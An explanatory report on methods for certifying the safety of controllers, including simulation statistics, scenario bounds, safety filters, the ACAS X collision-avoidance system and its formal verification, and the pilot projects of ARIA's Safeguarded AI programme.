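Learned certificates have done well on digital hardware, which has discrete states. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes tiny networks that act as *ranking functions*, which count down towards an event that must eventually happen. Standard solvers verified the networks, and the method handled larger designs than traditional model checking.

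Engineers can also divide a long task into stages. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) certifies a controller for each stage and combines the results. If each of three stages has at least a 98% chance of success from wherever the previous stage ended, the whole task has at least a 94% chance of success.

### Counting failures in simulation

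Simulation can test a controller of any size, including one that nobody can analyse. If each independent run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance drops to 5% after 29,956 runs, so that many runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

In general, the test needs about 3/p runs. Testing against the limit of one in a billion used for airliners would take about three billion runs. One processor can finish them in 35 days if each run takes a millisecond, but needs about 5,700 years if each takes a minute.

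The team has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after a failure weakens the claim. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. Good controllers can fail the test. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 280,000.

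The result holds only if the simulator is realistic and the runs are independent samples of the conditions that the controller will meet. If 30,000 runs all use the same recorded storm, they give little evidence of how the controller will perform in other storms.

### Plans fitted to sampled scenarios

The 3/p rule applies to a controller that the team chose before the test. If the team uses the samples to choose a plan, the plan will fit them better than it fits new cases. The *scenario approach* accounts for this. It finds the cheapest plan that works in all N sampled scenarios, then bounds the chance that a new scenario breaks the plan. Kong and colleagues use this version of the rule:

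N ≥ 2 · (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

Here d is the number of quantities that the plan sets, ε is the permitted chance that the plan fails in a new scenario, and δ is the chance that the samples were misleading. Suppose a depot sets stock levels for ten hospitals, so d = 10, and wants ε = 1% and δ = one in a million. It needs 4,764 demand scenarios, whereas a plan chosen before the scenarios were sampled could be tested to the same standard with only 1,375.

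*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that the approach is appealing because it works for any probability distribution. However, the constraints must be *convex*, which means that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Stock levels can meet this condition if fractions of a pack are allowed. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) applies the approach to power-plant scheduling, which involves decisions to switch generators on or off. Such decisions do not meet the condition, so they need additional theory.

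The scenarios must also be independent, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states. A hundred consecutive days of weather are not a hundred independent scenarios, because a heatwave can last for weeks.

### False positives in adaptive clinical trials

Medicine regulators want to limit the chance that a trial declares an ineffective treatment effective, often to 2.5%. An *adaptive* trial changes its course as results arrive, for example by dropping the worst treatment halfway through. Its false-positive rate often has no formula, so designers simulate the trial with assumed recovery rates. But the limit should hold for any plausible recovery rates, and a finite set of simulations leaves the rates in between unchecked.

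Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, found a way to close these gaps with a proof. A small change in the true recovery rates changes the probability of any set of trial results only slightly, so the false-positive rate cannot jump between two nearby simulated points. The simplest case is a test result that follows a normal distribution with variance 1. If the false-positive rate is a at one value of the mean, then at a distance v from that value it is at most:

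a^(1−1/q) · e^((q−1)v²/2), for any q ≥ 1

With a = 2.4%, v = 0.01 and q = 273, this gives 2.47%. A known rate at one point therefore bounds the rate at every mean within 0.01 of it. For a whole trial, the researchers cover the range of possible recovery rates with small tiles and simulate one point in each. They then make the rule for declaring success strict enough to keep the rate within the limit across every tile, with an allowance for the randomness of the simulations.

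They applied this to a trial design with three treatments, a control group and up to 800 patients, which an official of the US Food and Drug Administration had suggested. The proof took 38.6 million tiles and 960 billion simulated trials, which one graphics processor completed in five days. Using the smallest tiles and the most simulations everywhere would have required about 160 million times as many simulated trials. The researchers estimate that the highest false-positive rate was actually about 2.3%, so the proof made the design only slightly stricter than necessary.

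The highest false-positive rate occurred when one treatment was much worse than the others, not when all three were equal to the control, which is the obvious case to simulate. The guarantee covers recovery rates between 27% and 73%, and the researchers found that the false-positive rate rises to about 3.1% if the bad treatment's recovery rate falls far enough below that range. With more than about four unknown rates, the method needs an impractical number of simulations.

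Designers also have to leave a margin for chance in the simulations, because a simulation can show that a rate is below a limit but not that it is exactly equal to it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reports simulations of a standard test with a 5% limit on its false-positive rate, covering 252 scenarios with 100,000 simulated studies in each. The upper confidence bound on that rate was 5.41%, so the test failed. With the test's own threshold set to 4.52%, the bound fell to 4.93% and the test passed.

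### Certifying a controller or filtering its actions

Engineers who certify a whole controller have to certify it again whenever they retrain it. They can instead put a filter between the controller and the machine to check each action and replace unsafe ones, as the symbolic guardrails for airline agents did. A proof about the filter then holds for any controller used with it.

Many filters use a *barrier function*, which measures how far the system is from danger. Suppose a tank is 10 metres deep and the filter lets the level rise each minute by at most a fifth of the remaining space. The remaining space then never reaches zero, so the tank cannot overflow. At a level of 4 metres, the limit is 1.2 metres, so the filter lets the controller raise the level by 1 metre. At 8 metres, the filter reduces the same rise to 0.4 metres. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*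 (2026) proves, for a broad class of systems, that filters of this kind leave an action unchanged if it already meets the constraints.

With the filter, filling the tank from 8 to 9.5 metres takes seven minutes instead of two. If the filter let the water fill up to half the remaining space each minute, the delay would disappear, but an unexpected inflow would be more likely to cause an overflow.

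Random events make filtering harder because small risks add up. If a filter permits any action with a risk of up to 0.1%, a controller that takes 1,000 such actions can have a 63% chance of at least one failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic filters, also called *shields*, do not guarantee a limit on the total risk. It describes filters that do guarantee one, but proves that none of them can also permit everything that is safe.

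A small example shows the conflict. A van goes north or south with equal probability, each route has a shortcut with a 1.6% risk, and the total risk must not exceed 1%. A controller that takes only one of the shortcuts has a total risk of 0.8%, but one that takes whichever shortcut is on its route has a total risk of 1.6%. When the van goes north, the filter has no information about what the controller would have done in the south. If it permits both shortcuts, the total risk can exceed the limit, and if it blocks one, it interferes with a safe controller that takes only that shortcut. Someone who certifies the whole controller can avoid this problem by examining both routes.

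A filter may reduce performance only slightly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that limits the total risk and still lets the controller come close to the best reward possible within that limit. A filter can also improve performance by preventing serious mistakes during training. In one of the two small simulated worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent without a filter never learned to avoid an opponent, while the filtered agent could concentrate on reaching its goal. The battery controller of Mylonas and colleagues likewise earned more with a safety layer than two rivals did without one. These results come from simulations, and a filter in a factory or on a grid could reduce performance more if its model has to rest on very cautious assumptions.

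Filtering suits an AI controller that changes often, as long as the filter can check each action in time and always has a safe action available. Certifying the whole controller makes more sense if it rarely changes and is small enough to analyse, or if the specification limits the total risk over a long period.

### Choosing among the four

| Guarantee | Best suited to | Main assumptions | Approximate limit |
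|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation bound | The cost of a plan or schedule | Costs and constraints are right | Over 1,000 generators in 20 minutes with an ordinary solver; far less with a full certificate |
| Exact check or proof | Software and systems with discrete states | The rules and probabilities cover the real system | About 10 million listed states; for a proof assistant, whether anyone can find the proof |
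| Supermartingale certificate | Random motion with very many or infinitely many states | The probabilities are right and the conditions hold everywhere | A formula can cover any size; learned ones reach about five dimensions |
| Statistics from simulation | Large or opaque systems | The simulator is realistic and the runs are independent | About 3/p runs for a failure rate of p |

If the claim is about cost, an optimisation bound is the natural choice. For a safety claim, simulating first makes sense even if the team wants a proof, because a few hundred runs may expose a failure that would make the proof impossible. If the permitted failure rate is about 1 in 10,000 and each run takes seconds, simulation may be enough. If the rate is one in a billion, the team should look for a part of the system small enough for an exact check or a supermartingale.

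Many systems need more than one kind of certificate. A hospital could use an optimisation bound for its delivery costs, an exact check for its generator and simulation for its staff rota. If the generator has at most a 0.4% chance of failing and the rota at most a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.5%, whether or not the failures are independent. The 0.1% bound comes from simulation and has a confidence level of 95%, which the hospital should report with the total.

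## A complete case: collision avoidance between aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close and tells them whether to climb or descend. People stated the problem formally, a computer calculated the system's decisions, and a separate team compared those decisions with a mathematical proof. Few industrial systems have gone through all these steps, and the published accounts of ACAS X are detailed enough to follow each step.

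### The hand-written rules

After collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people, the US Congress required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now have it. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates how soon and how closely they will pass. If both numbers are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the one that gives more separation.

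Real aircraft level off unexpectedly and pilots sometimes disobey, so engineers added many special rules to TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which a needed rule was missing. TCAS told one airliner to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. Reversing the other crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

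Changing TCAS is slow because each new rule can interact with the old ones. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it changed little. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. More than 80% of the alerts recorded in the United States came during normal operations, most often when two aircraft were legally passing 500 feet apart vertically.

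### States, advisories and costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began research on a replacement in 2009. It funded MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues first reported on the new approach in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). Engineers would describe how aircraft behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer would work out when to alert, instead of the engineers writing the rules themselves.

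Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out a simple version as a Markov decision process. Its state has five parts:

| Part of the state | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 | 21 |
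| Other aircraft's vertical speed | The same | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Current advisory and seconds until the pilot responds | No advisory, or one of six with a countdown | 23 |

Multiplying these numbers gives about 8.7 million states. The actions are the advisories. The first advisory can be to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500, reverse it or cancel it.

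In the model, the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g. The pilot responds faster and more strongly to later advisories. The rest of the time, each aircraft's vertical acceleration varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The engineers chose this figure for the simple version but noted that it could be estimated from radar data. For testing, they used a much more detailed model of encounters, which Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to nine months of American radar records.

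In the model, a near-collision, where two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening, and each second without an alert earns a reward of 0.0001. An alert is therefore worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", but they varied the alert penalty from 0 to 1 and plotted safety against the number of alerts, so that others could choose the balance between the two.

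This statement has an objective but no specification. Safety is one cost in a weighted sum, so a table with a slightly higher risk can score better if it avoids enough alerts. The calculation can therefore find the best table for the chosen costs without showing that the table is safe enough.

### Calculating the table

The computer uses *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. At that moment, a state costs 1 if the heights differ by less than 100 feet. For each state one second earlier, the computer considers every available advisory and adds its immediate cost to the average cost of the states that may follow. It then repeats the calculation for two seconds before, and so on back to 40. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then:

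J(s) = min over advisories [ cost + Σ P(s′)·J(s′) ]

The calculation accounts for every possible flight path without listing them, which would be impossible because they outnumber the particles in the universe. The 2011 version took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table. By 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes and the table was about 300 megabytes.

In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second. Because sensors are imprecise, the estimate is a set of possible states with a probability for each. The system looks up the cost of each advisory in those states, interpolating between grid points, and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent.

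Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are at nearly the same height, the new table sometimes delays its alert, unlike TCAS, because a few more seconds may show which aircraft will end up higher. The simple table also never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because the model assumes that no pilot can respond in less than that. Some pilots do respond faster, so this would be a mistake in a real cockpit. The engineers corrected it by giving the model a range of response times.

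### Simulated results

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters. There were 3 near-collisions with the new table and 169 with TCAS, although TCAS alerted 44% more often. But the simulator used the same motion model as the optimiser, which favoured the new table. The advantage was smaller in later tests on encounters from the radar-based model. Compared with TCAS, the 2012 version reduced the risk of near-collision by about 46% and the 2013 version by 59%.

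Holland and colleagues report the 2013 result as a *risk ratio*, the chance of a near-collision with the system divided by the chance without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near-collisions that the system caused by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Their paper gives the reduction in alerts as 59% in its summary and 50% in its text.

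Most of this evidence has to come from simulation because real collisions are so rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate of about one per 100 million flight hours for jet airliners. By the 3/p rule, a new system would need about 300 million flight hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

### What the experts disliked

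The first tables of the 2013 project were safer than TCAS, but pilots would not have accepted them. The tables reversed their advice nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one encounter, the system's advice changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The early tables also gave fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive ones that make a pilot climb or descend.

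Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions. For each one, it adjusted the penalties, recalculated the table, and replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Experts also examined hundreds of encounters individually. To stop the repeated reversals, the team raised the penalty for the first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite, so the system could reverse its advice at most once. It also penalised advice that differed sharply from the aircraft's current motion, so the system more often told pilots to level off, as many already intended to.

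The final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS and gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts. But it strengthened its advice 6% more often, because it started with gentler instructions. The team used the same recorded encounters for tuning and for the comparison, which may make the result look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because a limited set of penalties cannot closely fit 100,000 encounters.

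Changing the cost function could not fix every problem. The 2012 version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The model did not include such approaches, so the optimiser treated two aircraft descending side by side as a collision risk. The developers handled this with a separate table for parallel approaches.

### Regions proved safe

No system can prevent every near-collision, because two aircraft may already be too close when they detect each other. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore looked for the situations in which each advisory is certain to work. They described these *safe regions* with formulas, proved the formulas correct, and compared them with the advice in the actual table.

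The researchers' hybrid model assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who complies within the expected time and with at least the expected acceleration. They proved that in this model the aircraft never come within the near-collision limits if they start in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when issued. They checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

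To see how such a region arises, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching each other at 500 feet per second, and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot stays level for five seconds, then accelerates upwards at g/4, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climbing speed after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain 100 feet in all. The whole manoeuvre takes about 10.6 seconds, during which the aircraft must stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally. The advice is therefore safe only if they are at least 5,800 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

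For delayed responses, the proof allows for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction at g/3 during the five-second delay. In the example, the aircraft would then be 134 feet lower and descending fast before it began to recover, and it would need about 30 seconds' warning instead of 10.6. TCAS and ACAS X both alert later than that in Holland and colleagues' example of a level head-on encounter. An advisory outside the safe region is not necessarily dangerous, however, because few pilots would dive when told to climb and the system could strengthen its advice.

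The researchers also had to make the regions easy to compute. The natural formula refers to every future moment, which is convenient for a proof but too slow for checking a table that produces at least half a trillion cases. They worked out the boundary of each region by hand as a set of curves and lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the original formula. They then checked the table's advice at its grid points, but this check did not cover the points in between, where the system interpolates.

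### Counterexamples

The comparison showed that parts of the table were safe under the assumptions. It also found situations where following the advice could lead to a near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. However, the 2015 proof required each advisory to remain safe if the pilot followed it forever, so in some of these situations ACAS X would have corrected the advisory in time.

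For example, suppose ACAS X tells a pilot in level flight "do not climb" when another aircraft is 50 feet above. The pilot can obey by staying level and still have a near-collision. But if there is time to follow up with "descend", the first advisory may be reasonable because it avoids disturbing the pilot too early. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to accept an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. This tested gentle advisories more fairly and exposed further unexpected behaviour in the table.

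The assumption that the intruder flies straight is harder to defend, since its pilot may also try to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible manoeuvres. It proves that the other pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision, under conditions that limit how sharply the intruder can accelerate. The limit is needed because no manoeuvre is sure to escape a more agile aircraft.

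### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, advises left and right turns. An early table for it filled more than two gigabytes. Researchers reduced the storage to less than three megabytes by training 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. However, a network that imitates a table well on average may still give bad advice in particular situations.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested the networks with Reluplex, a verifier they wrote for this type of network. Each network has 300 units that are either active or inactive for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex considers a unit's two states separately only when it must. For instance, it proved that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, most of the networks never rate "no alert" as the best choice. It also found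 inputs on which some networks broke other rules.

Each of these proofs covers a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters with the same early networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the network's advice and an intruder flying straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. A network can therefore satisfy every rule it was checked against and still fail to prevent a collision.

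### Effort and evidence

| Stage | Reported effort | Support for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a table | Ten minutes or less of computing | Proof of the lowest expected cost, for the grid model only |
| Retuning the costs | Fifteen months and nine versions | Statistics from simulated and recorded encounters |
| Proving the safe regions | Hundreds of hours of work with the theorem prover | Proof, if aircraft and pilots behave as assumed |
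| Trying the system in the air | A flight test planned for August 2013, with twelve scenarios from normal traffic and some staged conflicts | Testing |

Kochenderfer and colleagues name about fifteen people at Lincoln Laboratory, including themselves, who worked on ACAS X. Verifying the system required more specialists. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) records that its authors' group became the independent verification team in 2013. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) write that tools for validating the system were expensive and slow to develop.

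The figure for the proof comes from *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for deriving the boundaries of such regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduces another part of the work by showing how to transfer the original safety proof from one description of a region to the other. Such tools matter because developers revise the table often. The safe regions do not depend on any one table, so the team can compare each new version with them without repeating the proof.

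Formalisation made ACAS X much easier to change than TCAS. ACAS X went through nine versions in fifteen months, while one small update to TCAS took nearly six years. However, those six years included validation that the nine versions had not yet undergone.

### Standards and use

The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018, about five years after work on standards was due to start. RTCA published standards for large drones in 2020 and small drones in 2022. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* also lists a version for helicopters and air taxis, and reports billions of hours of simulated flight across the ACAS X family.

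Adoption has been slower than the developers hoped. In 2015 they expected airliners to start using ACAS X around 2020, but TCAS is still far more common. American legislation may improve the data available to both systems. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that in November 2026, after a 2025 collision near Washington, House and Senate negotiators agreed on requirements for equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. They were still negotiating the provisions on military aircraft. TCAS uses these broadcasts only to help track traffic and switches to its own radio measurements well before it issues an advisory, whereas ACAS X can use them to choose the advisory.

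## What pilot projects in energy, medicine, transport and telecoms have produced

The developers of ACAS X had a single product, years of radar and accident records, and laws that already required airlines to carry such equipment. ARIA wanted to find out whether AI could bring similar methods to industries without those advantages. When it launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, it aimed to have an operator using a certified system by 2028. By early December 2026, only one of the programme's nine pilot projects appeared to have published a controller with detailed test results, and none appeared to have published a certified one.

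### How the programme changed direction

Under the original plan, some teams would write languages and software for models, specifications and certificates. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that could use these tools, and other teams would apply the results in industry. ARIA called this a "gatekeeper" workflow, because a verifier would check the AI's work before anyone relied on it. According to the notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, the applications work was meant to demonstrate this workflow.

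In the pilots' first phase, teams had to learn what customers needed, collect requirements, look for data or simulators, and design tests for controllers, according to the copy of ARIA's 2024 call on Funds for Companies. They would get prototypes of the new tools only in a second phase, so the first phase was not going to produce certified controllers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had joined the first phase by April 2025.

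In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its £18 million project to develop specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that ordinary commercial models would therefore soon acquire many of the skills ARIA had planned to pay for. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools.

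By May 2026 ARIA had also cancelled the second phase for power grids, factories and other physical systems. The pilots were meant to show a safer way to sell powerful AI, in which customers would receive a checked controller or plan instead of a chatbot that might also help with dangerous requests. This approach assumed that developers might keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA states on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified that assumption. Ammann adds in the 2026 programme thesis that a timely international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

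ARIA made its decision while the pilots were still running, and none of its stated reasons was that a team had tried and failed to formalise a grid or a clinical trial. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that formalisation failed. But it leaves the original claim untested, because the teams lost the phase in which they would have used the new tools to build and certify controllers. The reasons are also ARIA's own account, and a spectacular result would have given it a strong motive to continue. ARIA let the existing pilots finish and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress, without naming them.

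Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann now directs it. The programme is due to end in December 2027. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as later targets, and leaves open whether to invite more applications in 2027. The benefit sought from each one has also fallen, from billions of pounds in the 2024 call to the hundreds of millions a year mentioned in the new thesis.

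### Cybersecurity first

Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires, which gives attackers a way in. AI has made protecting these systems more urgent. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

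The call also argues that software is easier to model completely than most systems. If attackers can only send data to a program, every attack is an input or a sequence of inputs, so a proof that the program is secure for all of them rules out every such attack. The argument doesn't cover attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or pick up physical signals from the hardware. ARIA cites estimates that attacks that only send data account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost.

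Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA included the attackers because a specification can be incomplete and the surrounding code can rest on false assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues found both weaknesses in verified systems in 2017.

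ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. It has now awarded £22 million to eight projects, which the programme lists as its latest. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. If the first teams started on 1 September 2026 as planned, their first cycle ended in late October, so it is too early to expect much evidence. ARIA was due to inform a second batch of applicants by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

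### A thousand homes on one network

SAGEflex, which Thomas Morstyn leads at Oxford, has the most detailed published result of the pilots. It deals with devices such as home batteries, heat pumps and electric cars, and Britain expects to connect millions more of them. Small changes in when these devices run could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but one control room could not direct them all. Researchers therefore want to give each device its own AI controller, which acts alone but is trained to cooperate with the others.

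Grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees. Morstyn calls this lack of guarantees "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. The SAGEflex project therefore set out to develop safety specifications, a curriculum of test problems and a software platform. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the platform is also meant to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

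*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network with 123 connection points. Each home's controller could adjust one device, which was a battery in 334 homes, a heat pump in 333 and a small generator in 333. The controllers could not adjust the homes' rooftop solar panels or ordinary electricity use.

Their formal statement has a model, a specification and an objective. In the model, a heat pump changes the indoor temperature T as follows:

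next T = T + (Δt/C) · ((outdoor temperature − T)/R + h·P)

R measures the home's insulation, C is the heat needed to warm the home by one degree, P is the heat pump's electrical power and h is the heat the pump delivers per unit of electricity. This is the equation for the hospital's fridge with a heat source added. The researchers modelled the network with the full power-flow equations instead of the linear approximation, and covered all three phases, which are the separate circuits that share a power line.

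The specification requires the voltage everywhere to stay within 5% of its nominal value. Batteries must also end each day with enough charge for the next, and homes with a heat pump must be warm enough at the end of the day. The objective is to minimise the expected total cost of electricity, fuel and wear. Each controller is a neural network with just 16 units in its hidden layer. Every 15 minutes, it reads eight numbers, including the electricity price and the local voltage, and sets its device's power.

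During training, however, the limits become penalties. The program minimises the cost plus a weight λ times the size of each kind of violation V, and after every ten batches it raises the weights:

new λ = λ + 150·V

The penalty for breaking a limit therefore keeps rising for as long as the controllers keep breaking it. This means nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, as the hospital would with its £500 per missing megawatt-hour. But the penalty is still finite whenever training stops, so there is no proof that the controllers will obey the limit.

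Training covered 100,000 simulated days and took less than 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The slowest step is calculating how a change in each device's power would affect voltages across the network. GradMAP does this once per batch and reuses the result for 80 small updates. Because the result is accurate only near the point where GradMAP calculated it, a further penalty discourages large changes in the controllers' outputs. A version that recalculated the result for every update took three to five times as long to reach the same cost.

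The researchers then tested the controllers on data from a month that they had not used in training.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Total cost over 31 days in January | About 12% below a simple fixed rule |
| Worst voltage violation on one test day, after training without voltage limits | 3.62% of nominal voltage beyond the limit |
| The same, after training with voltage limits | 0.95% beyond the limit |
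| Total cost on that day, without and with voltage limits in training | $4,452, $4,724 |

Including the voltage limits in the controllers' training cut the worst violation by about three-quarters, from about 8 volts to 2 on a 230-volt scale, and raised the day's cost by 6%. The voltage still went outside the limits on all three phases at some point in the day. One of these phases had stayed within the limits when training did not include them. This may be because the penalty counts only the worst violation on the network at each moment, so training can lower the penalty by reducing the highest voltage even if other voltages rise past the limit. A penalty that counted every affected home might have produced a different result.

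The seriousness of the remaining violation depends on the voltage limit. Britain allows the supply to homes to be up to 10% above nominal, and the highest voltage that day was 6% above. That rule does not strictly apply to the test network, which operates at a higher voltage than household wiring, but an operator with wider limits might accept the result.

The 12% cost saving is also measured against a weak baseline. The fixed rule leaves batteries idle, keeps heat pumps at a constant temperature and runs generators at full power all day. No operator would run generators that way when electricity is cheap, so part of the saving probably comes from turning them down. The result shows that the controllers learned something useful, but not how much an operator would save compared with present practice.

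January is also an easy test of one of the main risks, because rooftop solar panels raise voltages most on sunny afternoons. And 31 days is a small sample. Even if the days had been independent and none had had a violation, the results would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9% of days break the limit.

Showing that violations occur on fewer than one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 simulated days without a violation, which the computer could run in under a minute at the speed of training. But the household records cover only 15 months, so those 3,000 days would reuse the same few hundred days of weather and demand. The controllers would also have to stop breaking the limit first. A learned certificate is not a realistic alternative for this network, because such certificates work for systems of up to about five dimensions and the network has at least 1,000, one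 for the state of each device.

GradMAP therefore makes progress on scale and cost, but it does not close the gap that Morstyn named. Its main use for a future guarantee may be its formal statement of the problem, because other teams can test filters and backup controllers against the exact network equations. Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller versions with 10 and 100 devices, which fits the curriculum that SAGEflex promised. The project's other listed output concerns AI data centres, which could help stabilise the grid's frequency by quickly limiting their processors' power.

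### The other eight pilots

SAILS, HASH's project on medicine supply chains, has published requirements and process models. A second Oxford pilot, under Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, concerns AI systems that analyse and automate business processes, such as approving purchases. The team planned to build a probabilistic model of each process and check it with the model checker PRISM. For instance, if a purchase order has a one-in-ten chance of being sent back each time a manager reviews it, PRISM could calculate that one order in 1,000 is sent back at least three times. The University of Oxford announced that the project was intended to produce a workflow and benchmarks, but the team does not appear to have published guarantees for a working business.

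The other six pilots appear to have published no formal model, specification or test results. This is weak evidence about whether they succeeded, because their task was to study customers' needs and find data, and companies often keep both confidential.

The methods in earlier sections at least suggest what kind of guarantee might be possible in each field. The last two columns of the table describe the field in general, not the teams' own plans.

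| Team | Problem | A guarantee within reach of existing methods | What it would assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindus Health and Oxford | Clinical trial design | A limit on false positives | Recovery rates lie in a stated range |
| Birmingham and AstraZeneca | Drug manufacturing | Temperature and similar conditions stay within tolerances | The process responds as the model predicts |
| York | Automated driving | A safe distance from the vehicle in front | How hard each vehicle can brake |
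| Exeter | Energy decisions | A bound on how far a plan is from the cheapest | Future prices and demand |
| Net AI | Mobile networks | A statistical limit on dropped calls | Future traffic resembles past traffic |
| Mind Foundry and WSP | Ageing infrastructure | A limit on the chance of failure under an inspection plan | How fast structures deteriorate |

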